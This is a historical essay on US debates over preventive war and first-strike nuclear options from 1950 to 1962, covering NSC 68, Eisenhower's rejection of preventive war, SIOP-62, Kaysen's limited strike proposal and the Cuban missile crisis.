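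Hoyt Vandenberg, the air force chief of staff, suspended him and announced that the air force was "primarily an instrument for peace". TIME later reported that his new assignment was to command a unit in Texas that trained aircraft mechanics.

Anderson had already published the argument behind the interview. In his volume of the Bombing Survey, which Gentile quotes, he wrote that an enemy commits "an overt act of war" when it builds a force intended for America's eventual destruction, which would make destroying that force first an act of defence.

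Anderson's argument fails at its first step, because no one can tell from a country's weapons how it intends to use them. Bombers can be used to start a war, but also to deter an attack or retaliate for one. Anderson had to assume that Soviet leaders intended to attack, which was the point in dispute. In the interview, he proposed asking Stalin whether he meant to destroy America, and added that Stalin had been saying yes all along. But communist predictions that capitalism would fall did not mean that Soviet leaders had decided to bomb the United States.

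The rule would also have justified a Soviet attack on the United States. American staffs had already planned atomic attacks on Soviet cities, and SAC was building the force to carry them out. Soviet leaders could easily have believed that this force was meant to destroy them eventually. By Anderson's reasoning, they could have bombed SAC's airfields at any time and called it defence. A rule that allows each of two armed rivals to attack the other makes both less safe.

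The word "eventual" is also a problem, because a government that is still building a force can decide never to use it. It may be deterred, change leaders or find something better to do. Anderson treated the years in between as if they did not matter. Calling the attack defensive also did not make it more likely to work, and he later admitted that he had made up the number of nests.

Anderson's removal is limited evidence that civilians had rejected his ideas. Vandenberg punished him for publicly challenging government policy. Anderson had taught the same ideas to officers for three years, and *TIME* remarked that he had only said publicly what many fighting men said privately. Other air force officers had made similar arguments in the service's own journal. Dale Smith wrote in a 1947 article, cited by Gentile, that "the best defense is the first offense in force". The following year Colonel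 Matthew Deichelmann wanted officers to enlighten the public so that the country's leaders would have the power to act against an enemy preparing to attack. Bernard Brodie wrote to Anderson on 2 September that the dismissal had presented Anderson's view to the country more forcefully than would otherwise have been possible.

Some Americans supported preventive war. *What Are We Waiting For* describes supporters who saw atomic bombs as an easy solution and knew little about how many the country had or how it would deliver them. The short history takes its title from a marching song that an admirer in New York wrote and sent to Matthews. People who write to a politician after a speech are not a fair sample of the country, so his letters are not evidence of how common this support was. But they suggest that Nitze's team may have overestimated how repugnant the public would find a surprise attack,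 at least before one happened.

Truman recalled in his memoirs that many people in the military had advocated preventive war. He thought the idea foolish and wrote, "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace."

### Eisenhower asks the question again

In August 1953 the Soviet Union tested its first thermonuclear weapon, which uses fusion and can be made far more powerful than an ordinary atomic bomb. On 8 September Eisenhower wrote in a memorandum to John Foster Dulles, his secretary of state, that to deter the Soviet Union the United States would have to be ready at every moment to inflict greater losses than it would suffer. If this went on indefinitely, he argued, the cost would drive the country either to war or to some form of dictatorship. Americans would then have to consider whether their duty to future generations required them to "initiate war at the most propitious moment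 that we could designate".

This argument for preventive war differed from that of Anderson and Nitze's team, who worried that America would lose its lead. Eisenhower worried about the cost of keeping it. Adding such a cost to the toy model shows why this matters. With a steady 90 per cent chance of winning, peace was worth up to 7.3 and war 7. Suppose that staying ahead costs 0.05 a year for ever, and that victory would end the expense. Over the whole future, this lowers the value of peace by 0.5, to at most 6.8, so war becomes the better choice. The expense of staying ahead can therefore make war attractive even to a state that is not declining.

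Eisenhower was asking a question, and his conclusion depended on the arms race being both endless and unaffordable. He spent much of his presidency trying to make it affordable by relying more on nuclear weapons and less on a large army. The memorandum shows that he was willing to think about preventive war in private, but not that he wanted one.

Officers soon gave Eisenhower more definite proposals. At the Air War College, Colonel Raymond Sleeper led a study in 1953 and 1954 called Project Control. It started from the premise that the United States could use its air superiority to change Soviet behaviour without necessarily fighting a full war. American aircraft would take control of Soviet airspace, and Washington would then make demands, including a Soviet withdrawal from Eastern Europe. If Moscow refused, the United States would increase the pressure, eventually to the point of bombing.

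Project Control was in effect an ultimatum that would probably have led to a preventive war, although it was meant to offer something short of one. It would have avoided war only if the Soviet Union gave in. Flying armed aircraft over a country without its permission is already a use of force, and Soviet air defences would have fired on them. The demands would also have left Soviet leaders with very little to lose by fighting.

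In May 1954 the Advance Study Group, a small body of officers working for the Joint Chiefs, openly proposed that the United States consider "deliberately precipitating war with the USSR in the near future", before Soviet thermonuclear weapons became a real menace. General Matthew Ridgway, the army chief of staff, wrote that the idea was contrary to "every principle upon which our Nation had been founded" and that most Americans would abhor it.

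Ridgway had professional reasons to distrust any plan for a quick victory from the air, since Eisenhower was cutting the army to pay for nuclear forces. But his written objection was moral, and close to that of Nitze's team. Because he led the army, his opposition would also make it much harder for the Joint Chiefs to send the president a united recommendation for war.

The memorandum that the Joint Chiefs of Staff sent to the secretary of defense on 23 June 1954 was milder. *Negotiations with the Soviet Bloc* predicted that the Soviet Union would neutralise American atomic superiority sometime between 1956 and 1959. The Soviet Union had already taken control of some 800 million people while it was weaker in atomic weapons, and the Chiefs expected worse once it caught up. They therefore recommended that the West decide on its "just demands" and press them "while the United States still holds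 atomic superiority".

The Joint Chiefs did not propose attacking first. They kept their advice within existing policy, and the military action they described was a response to communist aggression. But they wanted the United States to stop negotiating about disarmament, or anything else, until the Soviet Union had shown a basic change of attitude. The signs they listed were releasing the countries of Eastern Europe, pulling Soviet forces back to the Soviet border and removing the Iron Curtain. A country would normally make such concessions only after losing a war. The Joint Chiefs did not explain in the memorandum what the United States should do if Moscow ignored the demands and the deadline approached.

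Eisenhower gave his reasons publicly on 11 August 1954, when a reporter asked him about newspaper discussions of a preventive war against the communist powers. *U.S. Rejects Proposal For Preventive War*, a report in the New Zealand newspaper the *Press* two days later, summarises his reply. Eisenhower took the term to mean a quick police action now to avoid a terrible cataclysm later, and thought this impossible. He asked how a war could be preventive if one of its features was cities lying in ruins. When another reporter asked whether he meant this only in military terms, he said there were also political, moral and all sorts of other reasons against it.

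Eisenhower's military reason differed from the one Nitze's team had given. They had feared that the Red Army would take Europe, while he was thinking about bombs destroying cities, which a preventive attack was supposed to avert. At the same press conference he rejected a proposal by General Mark Clark, the former American commander in the Far East, to break off diplomatic relations with Moscow. In doing so he also rejected part of what the Joint Chiefs wanted, since a president who thought it important to keep talking was unlikely to suspend negotiations until Eastern Europe was free.

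### How the rejection became written policy

In December 1954 the planning board of the National Security Council (1954) wrote in NSC 5440, its draft of a new basic security policy, that the "United States and its allies must reject the concept of preventive war". The same sentence also ruled out acts intended to provoke war, because a government that wanted a war but not the blame for starting it could have tried to goad the Soviet Union into firing first. Eisenhower approved the final version, NSC 5501, in January 1955 with the sentence still in it.

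Most advocates of attack wanted to stop the growth of Soviet nuclear forces. Elsewhere in the draft, the board wrote that the United States and its allies had no foreseeable prospect of doing this except through agreements that both sides accepted or through "large-scale military action". It considered such action unacceptable to both the United States and its main allies. The board therefore accepted that Soviet nuclear power would grow and looked for a way to live with it, without claiming that an attack could never work.

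The board thought this possible because it did not expect the growth to lead to an attack. It estimated that within about five years the Soviet Union would almost certainly be able to strike a crippling blow at the United States, but that the United States could still do equal or greater damage in return if it protected its bombers. It judged that Soviet leaders put the survival of their regime first and would almost certainly not start a general war unless they believed they could destroy or neutralise the American force before it was used. The board expected them to become bolder in local conflicts instead.

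This undermines the usual case for preventive war more directly than the moral objections do. The Advance Study Group's argument depended on the Soviet Union becoming a deadly danger once it had enough bombs. If a secure American force would still deter it, waiting was much less dangerous than the group supposed, and a war in 1954 would have caused the destruction it was meant to prevent. The board could have been wrong about Soviet intentions, and it recognised that war might still come through miscalculation or a Soviet technical breakthrough. But neither risk was a good reason to start a war that might otherwise never have happened.

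The board made another argument, which it left in brackets because it had not settled the wording. If communist leaders decided that the United States was bent on aggressive war, they might feel forced to start one themselves at a time of their choosing. The United States should therefore make clear, by what it said and did, that it did not intend to provoke war. The speeches of 1950 had made this worry realistic, since an open debate in Washington about the best moment to attack could have persuaded the Soviet Union to attack first.

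Allies limited American choices too. SAC still needed foreign bases, and the board's whole policy depended on allies continuing to provide them. The board expected those allies to grow more afraid of atomic war and less willing to take risks for places that did not directly concern them. The Joint Chiefs had been more willing to act alone, and wrote in June that American security might sometimes require action that not every ally would endorse. But allies were unlikely to lend their airfields for such a war, because their own cities would be the easiest to hit.

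Eisenhower's government rejected starting a war to preserve its lead, but it did not reject threatening nuclear war to resist communist aggression. The board wrote that if the only choices were to accept such aggression or to risk general war, the country had to be prepared to take the risk.

### Striking first on warning

Neither president ruled out hitting the Soviet Union first if a Soviet attack was already under way. Nitze's team had defined preventive war as any military attack that the United States made without first suffering one against itself or its allies. Because that definition also covered preemptive attacks, they made an exception for an American attack that was "demonstrably in the nature of a counter-attack" to a blow that was on its way or about to fall. They noted that modern weapons made landing the first blow increasingly valuable, and wanted American forces ready to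 strike, if possible, before the Soviet blow was delivered.

The distinctions look clear on paper, but there was a large gap in the middle:

| What the Soviet Union is doing | Could the United States strike first? |
|---|---|
| Building more bombs and bombers | No: NSC 68, NSC 5440 and NSC 5501 all rejected this |
| Reacting to a deliberate American provocation | No: NSC 5440 and NSC 5501 ruled out provoking a war |
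| Massing bombers on its airfields, for reasons that are unclear | Unsettled |
| About to attack, on evidence that demonstrates it | Yes, under NSC 68 |
| Sending bombers towards their targets | Yes, under NSC 68 |

In August 1950 the Joint Chiefs made it the first priority of Strategic Air Command (SAC) to strike targets such as bomber bases in order to blunt a Soviet atomic attack. SAC could do this in a purely defensive war. If the Red Army invaded Germany, SAC could bomb Soviet airfields before the bombers left them, and the United States would not have started the war. RAND uses the term "operational preemption" for such attacks, which come early in a war already under way and are meant to weaken the enemy before its forces act.

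A bomber base is worth much less as a target once the bombers have left. The Strategic Air Command (SAC) mission against Soviet bomber bases would therefore have worked better if SAC struck before a Soviet atomic attack, and best if Soviet crews were unprepared. The same aircraft, crews and target lists would have served for a preemptive or a preventive attack, so no one could have known from the plan alone which was intended. The two differed in the president's reason for giving the order and the strength of his evidence.

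Curtis LeMay, who commanded SAC until 1957, publicly supported civilian control. In *Embracing the Bomb*, a thesis based largely on the papers of air force generals, Cillessen (1997) found that the generals expected another country to be the aggressor in any atomic war and elected civilians to give the order to use the bomb. They also thought strategic bombing was more humane than a long ground war. Because they were sure that America would never fight an unjust war, they believed that whatever was militarily necessary was morally permissible. The weakness of this view is that an officer who is certain his country is never the aggressor can easily see the other side's preparations as aggression.

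LeMay's recorded remarks blur the distinction between preventive war and striking first against an imminent attack. According to a navy captain's notes from a SAC briefing in March 1954, someone asked how SAC's plans fitted in if the United States would not strike first. LeMay answered that this restraint sounded fine but did not fit American history, and he listed wars that he thought the country had started, beginning, as Matthews had, with the Revolution. He said he was not advocating preventive war, but that if the country were "pushed in the corner far enough", it would not hesitate to strike first. Being pushed into a corner could mean a political defeat or the loss of the American lead, without any attack being imminent.

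LeMay made a more troubling remark in September 1957 to Robert Sprague, a businessman helping to lead a study of national defence for Eisenhower. Sprague was visiting SAC and was worried by how few of its bombers could take off in time to escape a surprise attack. Sprague recalled LeMay replying that American reconnaissance aircraft were flying secret missions over the Soviet Union, and that if he saw the Russians massing their aircraft, he would destroy them before they left the ground. When Sprague objected that this was not national policy, LeMay said it was his own policy.

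This account rests only on Sprague's memory of a conversation, which he described publicly many years later, and LeMay may have been showing off to a visitor. But if LeMay did think this way, Eisenhower could not have taken his obedience for granted. Anderson, for all his enthusiasm, had asked for an order, whereas LeMay, if Sprague remembered correctly, was describing what he would do on his own judgement. By 1957 bombers were also stationed at bases that held finished nuclear weapons, which the civilian Atomic Energy Commission had kept from SAC in the 1940s.

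Even an obedient commander would have faced ambiguous evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a Soviet attack in any month is one in a thousand. Threatening bomber movements precede nine attacks in ten, but exercises and crises also cause them in one peaceful month in a hundred. When the movements appear, the chance that an attack is coming is still only about 8 per cent. In the other 92 per cent of cases, a preemptive attack would start a nuclear war when no Soviet attack was coming.

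A commander who expected to lose most of his bombers on the ground might still want to strike, because even an 8 per cent chance could seem intolerable to him. A president might rather accept that risk than kill millions of people on a false alarm. The choice between those risks belongs to the president, but the less time he had to make it, the more he would depend on the SAC commander's reading of the signs. The exception in NSC 68 required the threat to be demonstrable, but did not explain how it had to be demonstrated, or to whom.

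### Trachtenberg's "wasting asset"

Although Truman and Eisenhower formally rejected preventive war, fear of losing the nuclear lead may still have influenced their policies. The historian Marc Trachtenberg makes the strongest case that it did in *A "Wasting Asset"*, a 1988–89 article on American strategy from 1949 to 1954. He argues that American leaders expected to lose their nuclear superiority soon, that interest in preventive war went well beyond a few eccentric officers, and that worry about the changing balance affected how much risk the government would take.

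Trachtenberg thinks American leaders felt too weak in 1950 and 1951 to risk a general war, which helps explain why they were careful not to widen the war in Korea. Rearmament then gave them a large advantage. By 1953 and 1954 the government was more willing to threaten escalation, because it was stronger and expected its advantage to be temporary. He argues that preventive-war thinking influenced policies that stopped short of preventive war, not that Truman or Eisenhower adopted it.

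The documents support much of this. Nitze's team organized their whole paper around the danger they expected in 1954. In their memorandum of June 1954, the Joint Chiefs wanted to use American superiority for bargaining while it lasted, which is close to a summary of the idea. Eisenhower's memorandum to Dulles shows that the president himself was considering the question. Gentile likewise treats preventive war as natural to airmen's thinking, though he relies mostly on officers and officials who lacked the power to order one.

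The evidence that fear of decline governed presidents' decisions is weaker. Nitze's team wrote that the United States was "not prepared to threaten the use of our present atomic superiority" to force agreements on the Soviet Union. They treated this as a fact about American policy, and a government determined to use its lead before losing it would do nearly the opposite. Four years later the Joint Chiefs were still complaining that their government negotiated under unfavourable conditions. They would have had less reason to complain if fear of decline had governed policy.

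Caution in 1950 and 1951 also has simpler explanations. American troops were already committed in Korea, the army was short of men, and European allies feared that a wider war would reach them. Even a government that gave no thought to a temporary military advantage would have been careful. Rearmament, too, would have made sense for deterring a stronger Soviet Union, whether or not anyone hoped to exploit such an advantage.

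The best test of Trachtenberg's argument is what Eisenhower did when the American advantage was near its greatest. In 1953 he was prepared to consider using atomic weapons in Korea, which fits the argument, but he settled for an armistice that left the country divided. In 1954 he declined to send American forces to rescue the French in Indochina. That September he rejected a proposal from a majority of the Joint Chiefs to defend the small islands that the Chinese Nationalists held just off the mainland, and to bomb the mainland as part of that defence. Early in 1955 he and Dulles threatened to use force over the islands, but the crisis ended without an American attack. Trachtenberg is probably right that the fear of decline made American officials more anxious and their threats bolder, but Eisenhower took none of these chances to fight communist powers while the United States was still well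 ahead.

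## Which first-strike options reached Kennedy, and what became of them?

Two nuclear first-strike options reached President Kennedy in 1961. One was the war plan he inherited, which American forces could carry out preemptively if a Soviet attack seemed imminent. The other was a much smaller attack that a civilian on his staff sketched for use if fighting over Berlin went badly. Kennedy ordered neither, and the military never turned the smaller one into a plan. In October 1962 the Joint Chiefs urged him to attack Cuba to remove Soviet missiles, but he blockaded the island instead. Of the three proposals, only the attack on Cuba was mainly preventive.

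### One plan for every war

In the last weeks of Eisenhower's presidency, his government approved the Single Integrated Operational Plan for the 1962 budget year, or SIOP-62. By then SAC and the commanders in Europe, the Atlantic and the Pacific all had nuclear weapons and their own plans for using them. The Joint Chiefs wanted a single plan so that these forces would not waste bombs on the same targets or fly into each other's explosions.

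*The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan—1962 (SIOP-62)* (1961), the Joint Chiefs' briefing for Kennedy that September, describes how the planners worked. A study for Eisenhower had compared attacks on military targets, on cities and industry, and on a mixture of the two. It favoured the mixture, which Eisenhower approved in February 1960. A joint staff under General Thomas Power, the head of SAC, then cut a list of more than 80,000 potential targets to 3,729. Many of these were close together, so 1,060 aiming points covered them all. The planners assigned bombers and missiles from different bases to the same point until they had at least a 75 per cent chance of getting a weapon there.

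The full force had 2,244 aircraft and missiles carrying 3,267 nuclear weapons. Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011) also gives official estimates of 104 million deaths in China and 2.3 million in Poland. According to the National Security Archive, a Soviet city the size of Nagasaki would have received three 80-kiloton weapons, which together had twelve times the explosive power of the Nagasaki bomb. Eisenhower reportedly said that the plan "frighten[ed] the devil out of me", although he had approved the ideas behind it.

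SIOP-62 contained fourteen "options", but they differed only in how long the crews had to get ready. With almost no warning, the United States would launch 1,004 aircraft and missiles. With fourteen hours or more, it would launch everything. China was on the target list even if it had stayed out of the war. A president could spare some targets in Eastern Europe, and the Joint Chiefs conceded that he could also order the forces not to attack cities directly. They advised against doing so because the later waves depended on the damage done by the earlier ones, and aircraft that stayed behind might not survive to be used. The Chiefs also doubted that Soviet leaders could tell an attack on military targets from an attack on everything, since some 800 of the aiming points were military and many of those were near cities.

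American forces could carry out the plan in retaliation or, in the Chiefs' words, "as a preemptive measure". The National Security Archive's *US Nuclear War Plan Option Sought Destruction China Soviet Union Viable Societies* (2018) warns against confusing this with a first strike, by which it means an attack launched when the United States had no warning of a Soviet attack. The Chiefs expected some Soviet weapons to reach the United States "under any circumstances", even after a preemptive attack.

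### The briefing of July 1961

On 20 July 1961 the Net Evaluation Subcommittee briefed Kennedy. This small, very secret group under the National Security Council estimated what a nuclear war would do to both sides. In *U.S. Military Plan Nuclear First Strike 1963* (The American Prospect, 1994), James Galbraith and Heather Purcell argue that military and intelligence leaders used the meeting to present plans for a surprise attack on the Soviet Union in late 1963.

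Their main evidence is a short note by Colonel Howard Burris, military aide to Vice President Johnson, who had missed the meeting. Burris wrote that General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, described the report's assumption as "a surprise attack in late 1963, preceded by a period of heightened tensions". Burris did not record who the attacker would be. Kennedy asked whether anyone had assessed the damage a preemptive attack would do to the Soviet Union. He also asked about an attack in the winter of 1962, and CIA director Allen Dulles answered that it would be much less effective because there would be considerably fewer missiles. Galbraith and Purcell took these to be American missiles and concluded that officials expected the United States to have enough for a successful first strike by December 1963.

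Galbraith and Purcell had mistaken an estimate of a war's effects for a plan to start one. The National Security Archive's *Studies by Once Top Secret Government Entity Portrayed Terrible Costs* (2014) explains that the report's summary, which the government later declassified in part, describes a Soviet surprise attack on the United States and the American retaliation. Soviet submarines would open the war by firing missiles at SAC's bases. Between 48 and 71 million Americans would die outright, and after a month 67 million people would be dead in the Soviet Union and 76 million in China.

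Burris's note fits the official summary better than it fits their theory. Kennedy is unlikely to have asked whether anyone had ever studied an American preemptive attack if he had just heard a briefing on one. Dulles's answer makes as much sense if he meant Soviet missiles. The date is also unremarkable, because the subcommittee usually set its hypothetical wars two or three years ahead. Its 1957 report covered a hypothetical war in 1960, its 1958 report one in 1961, and its 1959 report one in 1962.

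Galbraith and Purcell were right about the American lead, which many people did not know about. According to an intelligence estimate later in 1961, the Soviet Union had only four intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) in place, while SIOP-62 assigned targets to 79 American ones, including those due to enter service by mid-1962. They were also right that Kennedy asked about striking first. The subcommittee's next two reports did examine American preemptive attacks. In 1962 it found that the balance after such a war would favour the United States, but in 1963 it found that neither country could avoid very severe damage, even if the United States launched first.

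Kennedy heard that last conclusion on 12 September 1963, just before the time when Galbraith and Purcell thought a first strike might have become possible. He took it to mean that the two countries had reached a nuclear stalemate. China had no bomb yet, so the stalemate did not extend to it, and Kennedy was by then interested in attacking its nuclear programme.

Several people who attended the 1961 briefing remembered that it disgusted Kennedy. He is said to have remarked to Dean Rusk, his secretary of state, "And we call ourselves the human race." The briefing also gave him little help with that summer's crisis, because it included no option for using American nuclear weapons short of using nearly all of them.

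### Kaysen's smaller first strike

That crisis concerned West Berlin, a Western-held city deep inside communist East Germany. In June 1961 Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had demanded a settlement by December that would end the Western powers' rights there. American plans called for ground forces to push through in growing numbers if the Soviet Union blocked the roads to the city. Soviet forces could probably beat each attempt, and the next step would then have been SIOP-62. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, had already warned him in July that that plan was "dangerously rigid".

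Carl Kaysen, a Harvard economist who had been working for Bundy for about a month, took up the problem in *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (Kaysen, 1961), dated 5 September. He asked whether killing more than half of the Soviet population was "an appropriate next step after the repulse of a three-division attack". He doubted that any president would be ready to take that step, so he wanted the United States to be prepared to start a general war with a first strike designed for that situation.

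His paper also raised the danger of a false alarm. SAC could launch its bombers on warning and recall them before they reached a control line about six hours from base, but the returning aircraft would need about eight hours before they could fly again. Commanders who knew this might refuse to believe an alarm was false once the bombers were in the air, because recalling them would leave the country weaker during a crisis.

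For the first strike, Kaysen chose only the targets from which the Soviet Union could attack the United States. He counted 88: 46 home bases for bombers, 26 northern bases where the bombers would refuel on the way, and 16 aiming points at no more than eight ICBM sites. The attack on the refuelling bases could come an hour later, which left 62 targets for the first wave. Of these, 21 were close enough to another target for one bomber to hit both within twenty minutes, so the first wave needed 41 bombers. Kaysen assumed that a quarter of the aircraft would turn back or be lost on the way, so he raised the number to 55.

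The bombers would spread out, cross the Soviet border at many places and fly too low for radar to detect them. No more than fifteen minutes would pass between the first bomb and the last. Kaysen preferred bombers to missiles because American missiles were still unreliable and inaccurate, and planners could not be sure they would arrive together.

The United States would hold back most of its forces and tell Khrushchev that it would spare Soviet cities as long as he spared American ones. Kaysen hoped that low Soviet casualties would also reduce "the irrational urge for revenge".

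| | SIOP-62, full force | Kaysen's raid |
|---|---|---|
| Aiming points | 1,077 | 88, of which 62 in the first wave |
| Attacking force | 2,258 aircraft and missiles | 55 bombers in the first wave |
| Soviet deaths | 54 per cent of the population within 72 hours | Probably not much more than 500,000, perhaps up to 1,000,000 |
| American deaths | At least 16 million | 5 to 13 million if a few megatons hit cities; fewer or far more in other cases |

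The figures in the table are Kaysen's, and his totals for SIOP-62 differ slightly from those in the Joint Chiefs' briefing.

Kaysen admitted a great deal of uncertainty. The Soviet Union might have more missile sites than he had counted. Its bombers might have moved to other airfields or already be in the air, and its submarines might be at sea. His allowance for losses, which he called "quite arbitrary", assumed that Soviet air defences would shoot down nothing. He had left the shorter-range missiles aimed at Western Europe for a later wave, or for a threat that might persuade Khrushchev not to fire them, so America's allies might have been hit even if the raid worked perfectly.

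The estimate of American deaths shows how little room the strike had for failure. Kaysen wrote that "people are easy to kill" in thermonuclear war, because a few large bombs could virtually wipe out New York and Chicago. In his sample calculation, a single Soviet ICBM carried seven megatons. SIOP-62 assigned several weapons to many targets, and its planners estimated an average chance of 87 per cent that at least one would go off at an aiming point. If Kaysen's smaller force had done as well at each of the sixteen missile points, and each result had been independent of the others, the chance of hitting all of them would have been about 11 per cent. A miss would not necessarily have let a missile escape, but one or two escaping missiles could have killed millions.

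Timing was also a problem. Kaysen drafted a request for a detailed study, for Kennedy to sign, that told the planners to assume both sides' forces were already on high alert. When Kennedy later asked how quickly Soviet missiles could be launched, Lemnitzer told him five to ten minutes if they were fuelled and their crews were ready. Some crews could therefore have fired between the first American bomb and the last. Surprise would have been far easier if the Soviet Union had suspected nothing, but a strike then would have been close to the preventive war that Eisenhower had rejected.

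Kaysen's best argument was that Kennedy might be choosing between the raid Kaysen proposed and the existing plan, SIOP-62, rather than between the raid and doing nothing. If Kennedy was going to start a nuclear war anyway, a small attack on military targets would be less destructive than an attack on everything, provided it worked. But having the smaller option might also have made nuclear war more likely. A president who had only SIOP-62 might accept a defeat in Berlin, while one who believed he could disarm the Soviet Union in an attack that killed half a million people might be more willing to start a war.

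Kaysen would have used the raid only after a serious defeat on the ground, to escalate a war already under way, so his option was not preventive. It does show that a civilian could draft a first strike because the military's own plan horrified him.

### Kennedy's questions and the generals' answers

General Maxwell Taylor, Kennedy's personal military adviser, received Kaysen's paper and gave the president a shorter version. On 19 September Taylor sent Lemnitzer a list of questions for General Power to answer at the White House the next day. The *Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to Gen. Lemnitzer* presents the questions as Kennedy's, but his staff probably wrote them, because the list's opening describes them as questions that "you may wish to ask".

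Kennedy's questions addressed the weaknesses that Kaysen had identified. According to Burr (2001), *New Documents from the Kennedy Administration*, he asked whether the forces could avoid attacking cities, government centres, China or Eastern Europe. He also asked about needless duplication of attacks, the danger of a false alarm and whether a limited first strike was feasible.

Power does not seem to have answered most of this. The only known record of the meeting is brief, and much of it concerns Power's doubts about the latest estimate that the Soviet Union had only about twenty ICBM launch pads. He wanted to resume U-2 spy flights over the Soviet Union to look for more. He also thought a Soviet surprise attack was a real risk, and advised that if general nuclear war was inevitable, the United States should strike first once it had found the main Soviet nuclear targets.

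Power's advice had a preventive element, since a war can seem inevitable long before any attack is imminent. His own doubts also weakened the advice, because if the Soviet Union had hidden missiles, the United States could not be sure it had found the targets he wanted to destroy. Kennedy did not comment on the advice, according to the record, but he was worried enough to ask for the launch times that Lemnitzer later supplied.

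Lemnitzer replied to Taylor on 11 October that SIOP-62 was "far better than anything previously in existence". The Joint Chiefs did not oppose flexibility in principle. In June they had agreed, as Lemnitzer (1961) wrote in *Memorandum from Gen. Lemnitzer to McNamara*, that the country needed more control over its response and should cause less unnecessary destruction. But Lemnitzer thought that forces that might not survive a Soviet attack had to be used quickly, and he promised more choice in the next year's plan. He did not object to striking first, which was already part of American planning, but he offered no smaller way of doing it.

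His concern about survival was reasonable for a plan of retaliation. If a surprise attack had destroyed the president's communications, surviving commanders would have needed simple orders. The concern was a weaker answer to Kaysen, who was describing a war that the United States would start at a time of its choosing, with its bases intact. Kaysen also suspected that the Chiefs' pessimism was partly self-fulfilling. SIOP-62's mass attacks would almost certainly alert Soviet forces in time to fire, but the planners treated Soviet retaliation as unavoidable whatever the United States did.

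Kaysen's paper appalled some of Kennedy's civilian staff. Fred Kaplan, a journalist who interviewed Kaysen, reports in *The Wizards of Armageddon* (1983) that Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy's counsel and speechwriter, shouted at Kaysen that he was crazy. Marcus Raskin, another White House aide, compared the calculations to the work of engineers who served the Nazi death camps. Paul Nitze, who had led the drafting of NSC 68 and was now a senior Pentagon official, also opposed limited nuclear options for Berlin, according to a biography published by Cornell University Press.

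Thomas Schelling, an economist and strategist, had offered Kennedy another approach in July. He thought nuclear weapons in Europe should be used to frighten Soviet leaders with the risk of a general war, not to destroy targets for military advantage. A president following Schelling would have used a few weapons and then bargained. Kaysen's raid also relied on bargaining, but only after bombers had tried to disarm the Soviet Union. Schelling's approach did not require the bombers to find every missile, but it was still a gamble that Khrushchev would stop before the war got out of hand.

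Khrushchev dropped his deadline on 17 October, and Kennedy never had to choose. Four days later Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, said in a speech Kennedy had approved that American forces could destroy any attacker even after being struck first. The government used its superiority to deter Khrushchev and urge him to negotiate, and the limited first strike remained a sketch. The revised war plan, SIOP-63, gave the president more choices, but according to the National Security Archive's *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill* (2007) it was still massively destructive.

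### Cuba, October 1962

On 16 October 1962 Kennedy learned that a U-2 had photographed Soviet missile sites under construction in Cuba. His secret recordings of many of the meetings that followed show how the options changed. That morning he and his advisers discussed an air strike on the missile sites alone, a wider strike that would also hit airfields and anti-aircraft missiles, and an invasion. Kennedy said they were certainly going to take out the missiles. Later that day Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, suggested a blockade to stop more weapons from arriving.

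Taylor, who had just replaced Lemnitzer as chairman of the Joint Chiefs, reported that his colleagues would rather take no military action than bomb only the missiles, a position that left Kennedy with a larger attack or none. They argued that bombing only the missiles would use up the advantage of surprise and leave Soviet aircraft in Cuba free to hit back. The Chiefs had made a similar argument about SIOP-62, which they also thought dangerous to carry out in part.

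The Chiefs met Kennedy on 19 October and recommended a surprise attack on the full list of military targets. Most of them also wanted an invasion. Curtis LeMay, by then the air force chief of staff, compared a blockade to the appeasement of Hitler at Munich and predicted that the Soviet Union would not retaliate if the United States attacked. Kennedy expected Khrushchev to respond by taking Berlin, which would leave the United States no reply except nuclear weapons. Kaysen had tried to solve that problem a year earlier, but it remained unsolved and now made an attack on Cuba more dangerous.

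Kennedy was cautious despite an enormous American advantage. Galbraith and Purcell quote a later count of about 1,500 B-47 and 500 B-52 bombers and more than 200 ICBMs, against a handful of unreliable Soviet ICBMs and 135 long-range bombers. LeMay thought this lead made it safe to attack. Kennedy thought even a few Soviet bombs on American cities would be a catastrophe, and a larger American arsenal could not guarantee that none would arrive.

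Some of his civilian advisers objected to launching the air strike without warning. Robert Kennedy, the attorney general and the president's brother, and George Ball, the under secretary of state, compared such an attack to Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor. But a warning would have given Soviet crews time to hide the missiles or prepare them for firing, which would have made the strike less likely to succeed.

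On 20 October Kennedy chose the blockade and ordered the air force to keep preparing the strike. The next day he asked General Walter Sweeney, who would have commanded the strike, what it could achieve. According to McNamara's notes, Sweeney said that even in the best conditions the aircraft would probably not destroy all the known missiles. Taylor said the most he could promise was 90 per cent. Their answers gave Kennedy another reason to keep to the blockade.

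The blockade could not remove the missiles already in Cuba, and it gave Soviet crews time to finish the sites. Its great advantage was that it killed nobody at the start, so Khrushchev had a chance to back down and Kennedy could still attack if he did not. Kennedy called it a "quarantine" when he announced it on 22 October, because a blockade is traditionally an act of war.

The Joint Chiefs kept arguing for an attack. On 27 October they recommended an air strike within two days unless there was clear evidence that the Soviet Union was dismantling the missiles, and an invasion a week after the strike. The same day a Soviet crew shot down a U-2 over Cuba and killed its pilot. Kennedy ordered no reprisal. That evening he had his brother tell the Soviet ambassador privately that American missiles would leave Turkey. On 28 October Khrushchev agreed to withdraw his missiles from Cuba in return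 for a public American promise not to invade.

The Chiefs disagreed strongly with Kennedy, but they carried out his orders. In his memoirs, Khrushchev claimed that Robert Kennedy had warned the Soviet ambassador that the military might overthrow the president. The memoirs' American editors found no evidence that Kennedy was acting out of such a fear. Khrushchev was repeating the conversation second-hand, and Robert Kennedy had an obvious reason to make the danger sound urgent, so the story is poor evidence that civilian control was close to failing.

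At a conference in Havana in 1992, a Soviet general, Anatoly Gribkov, revealed that Soviet forces in Cuba had possessed tactical nuclear weapons during the crisis, meant for use against an invading army or fleet. Historians working from Soviet records have since counted nearly a hundred warheads for these weapons. They have also counted about 42,000 Soviet troops, roughly four times the CIA's estimate at the time. American aircraft had photographed rocket launchers that could fire tactical nuclear weapons, but the US government did not know that the warheads were there.

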